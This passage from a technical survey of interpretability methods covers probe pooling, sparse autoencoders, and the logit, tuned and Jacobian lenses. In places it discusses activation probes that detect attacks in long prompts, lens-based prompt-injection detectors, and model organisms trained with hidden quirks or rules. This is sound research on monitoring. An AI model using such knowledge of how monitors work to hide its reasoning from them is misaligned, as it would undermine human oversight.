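With a linear score, averaging the activations before scoring gives the same result as averaging the token scores. The order matters when the probe has a hidden layer, and their formula applies the small network to each token before averaging.

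Another probe uses the same weights as the mean probe but keeps a running average in which recent tokens count most:

E_j = α(w·x_j) + (1 − α)E_{j−1}

E starts at zero, and the final score is the highest value E reaches anywhere in the text. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, as earlier work had done.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It first passes each activation through a small network to get y_j, and then computes

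f = Σ_j a_j(v·y_j), where a_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ_i exp(q·y_i)

The vector v determines a token's score and q determines its weight. A probe can have several such pairs, called heads, and add up their results.

Kramár and colleagues introduced two alternatives. MultiMax replaces each head's weighted average with its highest token score. Their rolling-means attention probe takes the attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and returns the highest of these averages.

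This example uses invented numbers to show how the rules differ. Suppose ordinary tokens score −1, tokens in a harmful passage score 6, and a total above zero counts as a detection. The first two columns contain the same ten-token harmful passage, and the last has one harmless token that happens to score 6. In the attention row, any token scoring 6 gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. The rolling mean is unweighted.

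| Rule | 20 tokens, harmful passage | 1,000 tokens, harmful passage | 1,000 tokens, one stray score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | −0.93 | −0.99 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 5.7 | 0.18 | −0.86 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Highest running average (α = 0.5) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Highest ten-token mean | 6 | 6 | −0.3 |

The mean misses the passage in the long text because 990 ordinary tokens outweigh it. Attention has the same problem in much longer texts, and its score would fall to −0.99 at 100,000 tokens. The maximum never misses the passage, but a single stray high score is enough to cause a false alarm, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. If token scores in harmless text were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum would be about 1.9 for 20 tokens and 3.2 for 1,000, so a cut-off set on short texts would produce more false alarms on long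 ones.

The ten-token mean handles all three cases here, partly because the passage happens to fill the window. A two-token passage would score only 0.4. This trade-off mattered for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, and those that used mean or attention pooling missed most attacks inside very long prompts.

### The assumption that concepts are directions

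A linear probe can find a property only if the network's activations shift in a consistent direction when the property is present. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks do represent concepts this way. In its strong form, an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions,

h ≈ Σ_i α_i φ_i

where φ_i is the direction for concept i and α_i is how strongly the concept is present. The weaker form claims this for only some concepts. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear probes on many models and concepts as support for the weaker form, but they also list counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. If a network arranged the days of the week around a circle, for instance, no single direction would be enough to identify the day. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

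Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture requires the network to represent features as directions, even though it is deep and nonlinear. Some parts of a transformer read the residual stream with a fixed matrix, including the unembedding matrix and the part of each attention head that copies information between positions. If later computation recovers a feature f from an activation h through such a matrix W, then there is a vector w, determined by W and f, for which w·h depends only on the value of f. If "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" express the same value, their activations must give the same w·h. They can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so the information that W reads about the feature lies along a direction that doesn't change with the context.

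The argument is sound, but the theorem covers only features that a linear reader can already recover, and it doesn't establish which concepts those are. A network could represent "deception" or "vowel sound" in a form that only its nonlinear parts can read. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to features that act through nonlinear gating, such as the way attention chooses which positions to read. They also acknowledge that they haven't determined when a feature occupies one direction and when it needs several. Their assumptions omit the normalisation that real models apply before the unembedding matrix.

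They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear unembedding matrix with a small nonlinear network. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, still well above the roughly 1% expected from guessing. The linear probe succeeded in all the runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and only in those. This is only a toy model, but it shows that a network can read information well that a linear probe mostly misses.

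The theory also suggests a probe that needs no labelled examples. If the model's activation for the word "France" points in the direction that represents France, the activations for the class names can serve as the probe's weights once their average is subtracted. On Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, Saurez and colleagues got 84% accuracy on sentences hinting at one of six kinds of animal, 83% for five countries and 52% for six emotions. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Using the model's own output to score the class names was much more accurate for animals and emotions, but slightly less accurate for countries.

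Even when a concept does have a direction, the training data may lead to the wrong one. *Truth is Universal* (2024) studied this in probes that separate true statements from false ones, using Llama 3 8B among other models that are small by today's standards. Earlier probes of this kind had failed to generalise, for example from affirmative statements to negated ones. The explanation it offers is that truth occupies at least two dimensions, roughly

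h ≈ μ + τt_G + τp t_P

where μ is an average activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds, while the effect of t_P reverses under negation.

If the training set has only affirmative statements, the difference of means is 2(t_G + t_P). On negated statements t_P changes sign, so the classes differ by 2(t_G − t_P). A probe along t_G + t_P separates their means by an amount proportional to ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², which is zero if the two vectors are equally long and negative if t_P is longer. A probe that works perfectly on affirmative statements could therefore perform at chance on negated ones, or label them backwards. Training on both kinds cancels t_P and leaves t_G, which generalised to unseen topics and types of statement. But *Truth is Universal* tested only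 a limited range of statements, and left open whether the result holds for larger models and whether altering these directions changes a model's output.

### Probing through a sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of concept directions, it may be possible to find those directions without labels and then train a probe on them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation h as a longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in), from which a second matrix rebuilds the activation as W_out z. Training minimises

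‖h − W_out z‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Each column of W_out is a learned direction, and each entry of z, called a latent, measures how strongly that direction is present. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms. Others don't: according to Barez and colleagues, 10–50% of the latents in a badly tuned SAE may almost never activate, and several latents may encode the same concept.

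Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether this intermediate step helps probes. Their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B had between about 16,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the classes and fitted logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods applied to the original activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

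To make the comparison realistic, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation score. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final test score. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. On some of those 14 tasks, the SAE probe scored best in validation without being any better than the alternatives, a risk that grows with every method added.

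Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful average advantage for SAE probes when they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or flipped up to half of the labels. SAEs might have helped more with such poor data because they bring in structure learned from a much larger set of activations. On eight tasks with altered inputs, such as text in a different language, plain logistic regression often generalised better than the SAE probe.

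The way they selected latents probably contributed. Choosing the latents with the largest difference between class means would leave out x₂ in the two-dimensional example, so the probe couldn't use it to cancel noise. Probes with more latents performed better, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. An SAE's reconstruction is also imperfect, so z may lack some of the information in the original activation.

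SAE probes have the advantage that a person can read what they depend on. In a probe for the phrase "living room", one of the eight latents with the largest class differences responded to objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that a language model ranked most relevant raised the AUROC on altered inputs by 0.024 for this probe and by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. Still, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler baselines could match much of what the SAEs revealed about spurious correlations and bad labels. A linear probe is the more direct tool for a property that a researcher can already label, as Barez and colleagues also advise. SAEs are better suited to exploring what an activation contains before anyone has chosen a label.

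## Reading activations as words: the logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model uses its unembedding matrix to turn vectors into words. The matrix normally receives only the residual stream that leaves the last layer, but the stream has the same width at every layer, so a researcher can apply the matrix earlier too. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 and called it the logit lens (a logit is a token's score before it is converted to a probability). The decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from one layer to the next, according to the summary in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023).

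### From a vector to a ranked list

The method has four steps.

1. Capture the residual stream vector h as it leaves some layer, at one token position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one score per vocabulary token.
4. Sort the tokens by score, or convert the scores to probabilities with a softmax.

As a formula,

scores = W_U · LN_final(h)

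At the last layer this is simply the model's own output.

Suppose a toy model has three layers, a residual stream with two coordinates and an output vocabulary of four words. Its input is "Not one hour but half". Its final normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of the vector's coordinates, and its unembedding matrix has the rows (3, 1) for "an", (1, 3) for "a", (−2, 2) for "hour" and (1, 0) for "past".

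| After layer | h | Normalised | "an" | "a" | "hour" | "past" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | "hour", 0.87 |
| 2 | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 2 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 | "a", 0.81 |
| 3 | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 4.4 | 2 | −2.4 | 1.4 | "an", 0.88 |

For example, the score of "an" after layer 2 is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.4 = 2. The bottom row is the model's actual prediction, and the rows above it come from the lens.

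Barez and colleagues write the lens as W_U h, without the normalisation. On the raw vector (1, 7), this gives "a" a score of 22 and a probability above 0.9999, instead of 0.81. In a real model, skipping the normalisation also skips its learned scale, which can change the ranking of the words. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which uses the lens on transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, applies the model's own final normalisation.

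Researchers usually show the results as a grid of layers and token positions, with the top word in each cell. That word is a guess about the next token, so the words at "hour" are candidates to follow "hour". The grid is easy to misread. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026, *PatchLens*) held a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, and participants were confused that the model predicts a token at every position and not only at the end.

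### When the coordinates match

If we read the table as the model first representing "hour", then predicting the article "a" and finally changing that prediction to "an", we assume that the intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the last one.

Belrose and colleagues show what the lens leaves out. If F_i is what layer i adds to the residual stream, the model's final scores are

W_U · LN_final(h + F_next + … + F_last)

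with one term for every layer still to come. The logit lens sets all of those terms to zero. Near the end of the model few terms remain, so this is often a reasonable approximation. Near the start almost the whole computation is missing, and the vector still mostly identifies the current token, which is a different job from predicting the next one.

Residual connections help keep the coordinates consistent across layers. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so a direction keeps its meaning until some layer changes it. To re-encode the information, a layer has to cancel part of the old vector and write a new version. Training usually discourages such large changes through weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours spreading a computation over many small steps. A layer can still re-encode the vector if that improves the final predictions enough.

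The toy model may be doing that. Suppose layer 3 swaps the two coordinates of every vector it receives, so that it adds (6, −6) to (1, 7) and gets (7, 1). Then (1, 7) is how layer 2 represents "an", and the model never favoured "a". The logit lens would produce the same table if the model had favoured "a" at layer 2, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

A vector can also have the right width but the wrong coordinates. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, applied the lens to the outputs of single attention heads in GPT-2 medium, on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". They padded each head's short vector with zeros to full width, compared its top 50 tokens with those of the whole attention part, and found no correspondence. When they first multiplied the vector by the matrix that attention uses to write to the residual stream, the lists overlapped, more so in deeper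 layers, apart from a drop near the end.

Some models are also much harder to read than GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues found that the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M. GPT-Neo also gave poor results, and nostalgebraist's workaround of running the model's last layer before decoding only partly fixed the problem.

### Fitting a translator for each layer

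The logit lens may favour some vocabulary items in every text, even where it gives plausible words. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues separately averaged the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities over many tokens. They then compared the two averages using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. The averages would agree if the lens's errors had no consistent direction.

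For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means the lens underestimated token probabilities by a factor of roughly 16 to 32, on a geometric average weighted by how often the model predicts each token. The corresponding difference between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was only 0.0068 bits.

This matters when tracking a word's probability through the layers. If the lens always gives "the" too low a probability at layer 10, that probability will tend to rise in later layers for every text, so a rise in one text is not evidence that something in that text led the model to predict "the".

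Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects the vector before decoding it:

scores = W_U · LN_final(A h + b)

Each layer has its own translator, which consists of a matrix A and a vector b. The vector b accounts for what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A allows for a change of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues found that such changes build up with depth. In Pythia 12B, the patterns of variation in the residual stream became less alike the further apart two layers were.

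Training leaves the model and W_U alone and adjusts only A and b, to minimise the average over many texts of

Σ_v p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

where p(v) is the model's final probability for token v and q(v) is the tuned lens's. This is the KL divergence again, now measured separately at every token position. In the toy model, if layer 3 always swaps the coordinates, the best translator for layer 2 has b = 0 and

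A = [ 0, 1 ]
    [ 1, 0 ]

It turns (1, 7) into (7, 1), and the lens then gives "an" a probability of 0.88, in agreement with the model.

Belrose and colleagues initialized every A to the identity matrix, so that each tuned lens began as a logit lens, and trained each lens for only 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on eight GPUs. Reusing the unembedding matrix leaves fewer parameters to train. For a model of width 4,096 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, A has 16.8 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have 205 million.

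The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much less vocabulary bias. A perplexity of 20 means that the lens is as uncertain on average as someone choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. A tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, as one fitted to Vicuna itself. All of these models are now several generations old, so it is unclear how large the improvement would be on current ones.

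The tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, not the true next word, so its training doesn't reward it for predicting text better than the model does. But it can still use anything that correlates with that output. If "half" usually leads to "an", the translator for layer 1 could learn to rank "an" first whenever the input is "half", before the model has done anything to work out the article. A lower perplexity would not show whether the prediction came from the model's computation or from an association the translator had learned.

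Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this with an experiment on Pythia 410M. They searched layer 18 for the directions whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output, then measured how much removing the same directions changed the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens uses features the model also uses, but it doesn't establish that the model has already formed the prediction at the layer where the lens decodes it.

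They also tried using the sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the input to hijack a model. On Pythia 12B, outlier detectors that used the tuned lens were perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and mostly outperformed the same detectors with the logit lens. However, a simpler detector did at least as well on eight of the nine by measuring how unusual the middle layer's activation was. Converting activations to words makes them easier for people to read, but it may add little when the goal is only to detect attacks automatically.

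### What a list of words can hide

A word that ranks first at a middle layer may have no effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues report that a workshop participant gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked high at several intermediate layers, but the top prediction at the final layer was "co", presumably for "copilot". The model may have produced a stereotyped answer and then suppressed it, but the participant had only one prompt, and the grid doesn't show whether "steward" contributed anything to the answer.

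Letter counting provides better evidence of overwriting. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly every prompt.

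Datta and colleagues trained linear probes for the count and used the logit lens to track how far the correct digit scored below the model's answer. They also copied activations between runs to see which parts of the model changed the result. They conclude that the models often compute the correct count, but that the MLPs in the last two layers, and sometimes the last layer's attention heads, then lower its score. The lens alone would have been weak evidence, because with only three likely answers, the correct digit can easily come first at some layer by chance. A later section discusses such chance hits.

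Belrose and colleagues saw something similar with the tuned lens when the examples in a prompt had wrong labels. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the answers decoded from three small models were most accurate in an early layer, at about 40–45%, and their accuracy fell to chance by the last layer.

A model can also use information that the lens doesn't put at the top of the list. Lincroft and colleagues ran a model on "The Eiffel Tower" and applied the lens to the layer 20 activation at "Tower". "France" came first and "Paris" third. But when they copied this activation into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". In other cases the relevant word might be hundreds of places down, or there might be no word for the information, as with the vowel sound of "hour".

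Words are also awkward units for describing a computation. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that every sense of "bug" shares one row of the unembedding matrix. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5 2B scored "bug" 20.4 above "insect", but that gap doesn't show how much of the support was for the software sense rather than the others.

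Synonyms and translations cause the reverse problem, because each has its own row. Suppose a lens gives "big", "large" and "huge" a probability of 0.2 each, and "red" 0.25. "Red" ranks first, although the words for size total 0.6, so someone who reads only the top word would conclude that the activation is about colour.

Sparse Readout Prism tries to fix this by splitting a token's score into contributions from features that several tokens share. It fits a sparse autoencoder to the rows of the unembedding matrix, so that each row is approximately a sum of a few feature directions. A token's score is then the sum of one term per feature, a common offset and an error. Using eight features per sense, the method identified the intended sense of ambiguous words in new contexts with 89.9% balanced accuracy on Qwen3.5 2B, compared with 40.8% after shuffling the training labels. The features depend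 on the autoencoder's training run, so another run may divide the same score differently.

A list is also harder to read when words are split into several tokens. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) chose the older Llama 2 13B for their main illustration because its tokenizer keeps the characters of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, whole. Newer tokenizers break these characters into bytes, so the lens outputs only fragments. *Beyond the Training Horizon* avoids the problem by using artificial tasks in which each intermediate state corresponds to one vocabulary item.

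### The language of the top tokens

When a multilingual model receives a prompt in Chinese, a lens applied to the model's middle layers may show English words. Researchers have taken these words as evidence that the model works partly in English. He et al. tested this by fitting lenses on different languages and applying them to the same activations.

One comparison used a linear map fitted by ridge regression, which is closely related to a tuned lens. One version was fitted on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, and both were applied to the same 80 prompts in Qwen3.5 9B. The two versions ranked different tokens first on 94% of prompts at layer 24 and on 24% at layer 29. Since the activations were identical, the language of the top token must have depended partly on the text used to fit the lens.

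They found the same with the Jacobian lens, which the next section explains and compares with these two. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the lens fitted on English text gave "London" and the one fitted on Chinese text gave the Chinese word for London. To rule out sampling noise, they fitted lenses to separate sets of texts in the same language on another model, Ministral 3 8B. Those lenses disagreed on 1–10% of prompts, compared with 64–100% for lenses fitted on different languages.

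The lenses often disagreed less than their top words suggested. In the London example, one feature of the unembedding matrix contributed most to both words. At that layer of Qwen, the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses gave different top tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most on 75%. The activation may therefore represent something about London that both words share, while the fitted lens determines which word ranks first.

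The plain logit lens has no fitting text, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. But it reads early activations with a matrix that training adapted to the last layer, and its vocabulary bias could favour one language or script. This could have affected the findings of Gurgurov and colleagues, who asked models to rewrite Malayalam words in five other scripts, including Arabic and Greek. In the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, pieces of the word in Latin letters often came first, with a probability above 0.1, before the model produced the target script.

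Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the model converts between scripts through a representation aligned with Latin letters. They showed that copying the outputs of five attention heads from a run on Hindi in Devanagari into a run on romanised Hindi could switch the model's output to Devanagari. This is strong evidence that those heads affect the choice of script. It is less clear that the model needs the Latin form as an intermediate step, because the lens would also show Latin letters if they were just the nearest tokens to a representation of the word's sound.

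### Recent checks on the logit lens

One way to check a lens is to compare it with a different method, such as Patchscopes. Patchscopes copies an activation into a separate run of the model, on a prompt designed to make the model describe what the activation contains. The model's later layers then process the copied vector, so it doesn't need to be in the last layer's coordinates.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the logit lens with Patchscopes while studying when a model settles on an answer relative to its written reasoning. The study covered nine open models and seven reasoning benchmarks. At the end of each reasoning step, they used the logit lens to find the probability of the correct answer token, and counted the answer as present if this exceeded 0.3. Patchscopes agreed with the lens on 75.6% of steps at mid-depth and 74.7% at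 the final layer. The logit lens alone found the answer on 0.0% of steps at mid-depth and 1.5% at the final layer.

So nearly all the disagreements were steps where Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative, meaning it rarely gives false alarms. The figures support this if we trust Patchscopes as the reference, but they are little evidence of how much the lens can find. A lens that never detected an answer at mid-depth would also give no false alarms, and it would agree with Patchscopes on 75.6% of steps if Patchscopes found answers on the other 24.4%. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of yes-or-no judgements in four further tests, but the same concern applies, because two methods that nearly always return "no" will agree almost perfectly.

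A mismatch of coordinates can't explain the disagreement at the final layer, because there the logit lens gives the model's exact output. A more likely reason is that the next token after a reasoning step is often the start of another sentence, even when the activation contains the answer. The logit lens can miss that answer because it decodes the activation as a prediction of the next token, while Patchscopes can extract information the model isn't about to put into words.

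Another check is to implant a behaviour in a model and see whether the lens exposes it. Researchers call such models "model organisms". *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 versions of the small model OLMo 2 1B, each trained to show one of three harmless quirks. Several training methods had damaged the models' other abilities. The logit lens recovered the quirk better in versions that kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between its success and their MMLU scores. The correlation with chat quality was 0.61.

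They found a similar pattern in 80 versions of Gemma 2 2B with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. After they retrained each version with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most as a guide to the rule in the versions whose knowledge and chat scores improved most. In both sets, the more capable models are the ones that fine-tuning damaged less, so neither comparison tests whether the lens works better on larger models.

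These are correlations, and the training method could separately affect both a model's abilities and how readable its activations are. A damaged model may also produce less coherent words at every layer. Either way, a logit lens that fails on a badly damaged test model might still work on an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a test model's general abilities before using it to judge an interpretability method.

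## Reading activations by their effect on later words: the Jacobian lens

The logit lens skips the later layers, and the tuned lens replaces them with a map trained to predict their output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how the later layers respond to a small change in the activation. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to look for concepts that the model uses but doesn't write down.

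In one test, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens returned "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it returned the next piece of "crookedly". The model's output contained only the copied sentence.

### Small changes and their average effect

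A derivative measures how much an output changes per unit of change in an input. When the input and output are both vectors, the Jacobian is the table of derivatives for each pair of input and output coordinates. For a residual stream of width d, the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the last layer is a d × d matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector changes as coordinate j of the earlier vector changes. Multiplying the matrix by a small change in the earlier vector closely approximates the resulting change in the final vector.

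In the toy model of the last section, layer 3 swapped the two coordinates of every vector, so its Jacobian was the same for every text. Real layers respond differently in different contexts. Suppose instead that layer 3 turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₂, h₁ + c·h₂), where c depends on the earlier words. The Jacobian is then

[ 0, 1 ]
[ 1, c ]

If c is 2 in half of all texts and −2 in the other half, the average Jacobian is the plain swap again. It turns the layer 2 vector (1, 7) into (7, 1), and the unembedding matrix then gives "an" a probability of 0.88. But in a text where c is 2, the model's actual final vector is (7, 15), and its top word is "a". The averaged lens shows what the vector tends to make the model output across many texts, and the output in any one text may differ.

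Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian because, on a single prompt, it mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with how the model is using the concept there. But any effect that changes direction with the context cancels out in the average, as c did. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes follow-up work by Ostrow and colleagues, which found that the lens favours directions whose effects stay consistent across positions and contexts.

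The average also runs over token positions. An activation affects the output at its own position and, through attention, the output at every later one. In "Not one hour but half", information about the sound of "hour" matters two words later, when the model has to choose between "an" and "a". The logit lens at "hour" treats the vector only as a prediction of the next word, "but". The J-lens averages over every source position t and every target position t′ from t onwards:

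J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, as with the logit lens:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no constant term, so it leaves out anything the later layers add regardless of the activation.

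Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ that corresponds to one vocabulary token. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its row with the activation, so each row works like a linear probe that needs no labels. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, once the linear parts of the normalisation are folded into W_U, each row is also the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the token's score fastest on average.

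### Computing the matrix

The following pseudocode is adapted from the version Gurnee and colleagues published. Here z is the residual stream at the target layer.

```
for each prompt:
    run the model and keep h[layer][t] for all layers and positions
    for i in 1 .. d:
        total = sum of z[t'][i] over all positions t'
        for each layer:
            G = gradient of total with respect to h[layer]
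            J_prompt[layer][row i] = mean of G over positions t

for each layer:
    J[layer] = mean of J_prompt[layer] over prompts
```

Each gradient takes one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to find how every part of a network affects a single number. The code sums over all target positions, including earlier ones, whose derivatives are zero because a token in these models can't affect the positions before it.

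Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the formula averages over target positions while the code sums over them. If all sequences have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, the two versions differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions, where activations tend to be unusual.

By default, Gurnee and colleagues fit the lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to the model's training data. For a model of width 4,096, this takes about 4.1 million backward passes, although software can run many at once. On Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens fit on only 10 prompts (about 41,000 backward passes at width 4,096) beat the logit and tuned lenses at recovering known intermediate concepts, and more data brought modest improvements. Other groups have therefore used small samples. Each lens in *J-lens / R-lens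 / Template-lens artifacts*, which includes some for the open model Qwen3.6 27B, uses 25 prompts.

The formula targets the last layer, but the default for Sonnet 4.5 is the penultimate layer. Including the last layer sometimes added noisy words to the readings, perhaps because that layer mostly makes fine adjustments to the next-token probabilities. Most other changes to the method made little difference, but holding the attention patterns fixed during the backward pass could increase the effect of the lens's directions on the model's output.

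Gurnee and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from restricting the text or leaving out certain positions. The choice of text can still matter, since He and colleagues got different top words from lenses fitted on English and on Chinese.

### Three lenses on the same prompts

To compare lenses, researchers need prompts where they know which intermediate concepts the model has to work out before it answers. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of such prompts, covering multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. Each intermediate concept was a single token that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the model's next word.

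For each prompt, the concept counted as recovered if the lens ranked it among the top k words at one chosen position, at any layer. The lens's score was the area under the curve of the share recovered against log k, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-hop questions and associations and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token would show little else.

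An undated web tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, ran the same six sets on a small model and reports these scores:

| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multi-hop questions | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Associations | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

This was one run with no error bars. The J-lens does better on poetry and associations, but both lenses score so close to zero there that the difference means little.

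The scoring rule may also favour lenses that show different words at different layers. A concept counts if it appears at any layer, so these lenses get more chances to match it. The tuned lens mostly repeats the same word across layers, so part of its low score may come from the rule.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether the directions affect the model. For each lens, they removed the intermediate concept's direction from the residual stream and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. On multi-hop tasks, removing the J-lens direction caused about twice as much change, in KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Because a large change could also come from general damage to the model, they then swapped one concept for another and checked whether the answer changed to match. Swaps using J-lens directions succeeded more often than swaps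 using the other lenses' directions at all three model sizes.

Removing the older lenses' directions had about half the effect, so it seems too strong to say, as Barez and colleagues do, that these lenses are largely useless for this sort of intervention.

Through most of the network, the J-lens's word probabilities were further from the model's actual next-token probabilities than the logit lens's were, and the tuned lens came closest at every depth. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's distance from the output a feature, because the lens isn't meant to predict the next word. That is reasonable, but it makes the lens harder to check. The intermediate concepts are known only for specially designed prompts, whereas next-token predictions can be compared with the model's output on any text.

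### Why the tuned lens shows the answer too early

One multi-hop prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". From lower to higher layers, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below about 58% of the network's depth it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" further down its list in some layers.

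Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the tuned lens's training, which rewards any association with the final output. The lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word the answer will be, then ranks the most likely word of that kind first.

A simple equation shows how a fitted map can differ from a derivative. Let h be how strongly an activation represents Mars, and z how strongly the final vector favours "red". Suppose

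z = a·h + c

where c is the contribution from the rest of the text. The derivative of z with respect to h is a, because c stays fixed. But a least-squares regression of z on h finds the slope

a + Cov(c, h) / Var(h)

Texts about Mars often contain other words that lead to "red", so c tends to be high when h is high. The regression then finds a positive slope even if a is zero and the Mars activation has no effect on "red". The tuned lens minimises a different error from least squares, but it can pick up the same kind of association.

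In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens because of its constant term b. Its matrix A is close to the identity there, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed b, its readings became almost the same as the logit lens's. They conclude that the tuned lens is ignoring the input at these layers. More exactly, it makes the same correction to the logit lens for every input. This correction reflects which words are common in the model's output, so it improves the average score without revealing anything about a particular activation.

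A mathematical analysis from August 2026 seems at first to contradict the contrast between derivatives and fitted maps. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares slope:

average of J = Cov(z, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where z and h are now whole vectors. The result follows from an identity known as Stein's lemma. On this basis they treat the J-lens as an approximation to the best linear readout of the model's expected future outputs.

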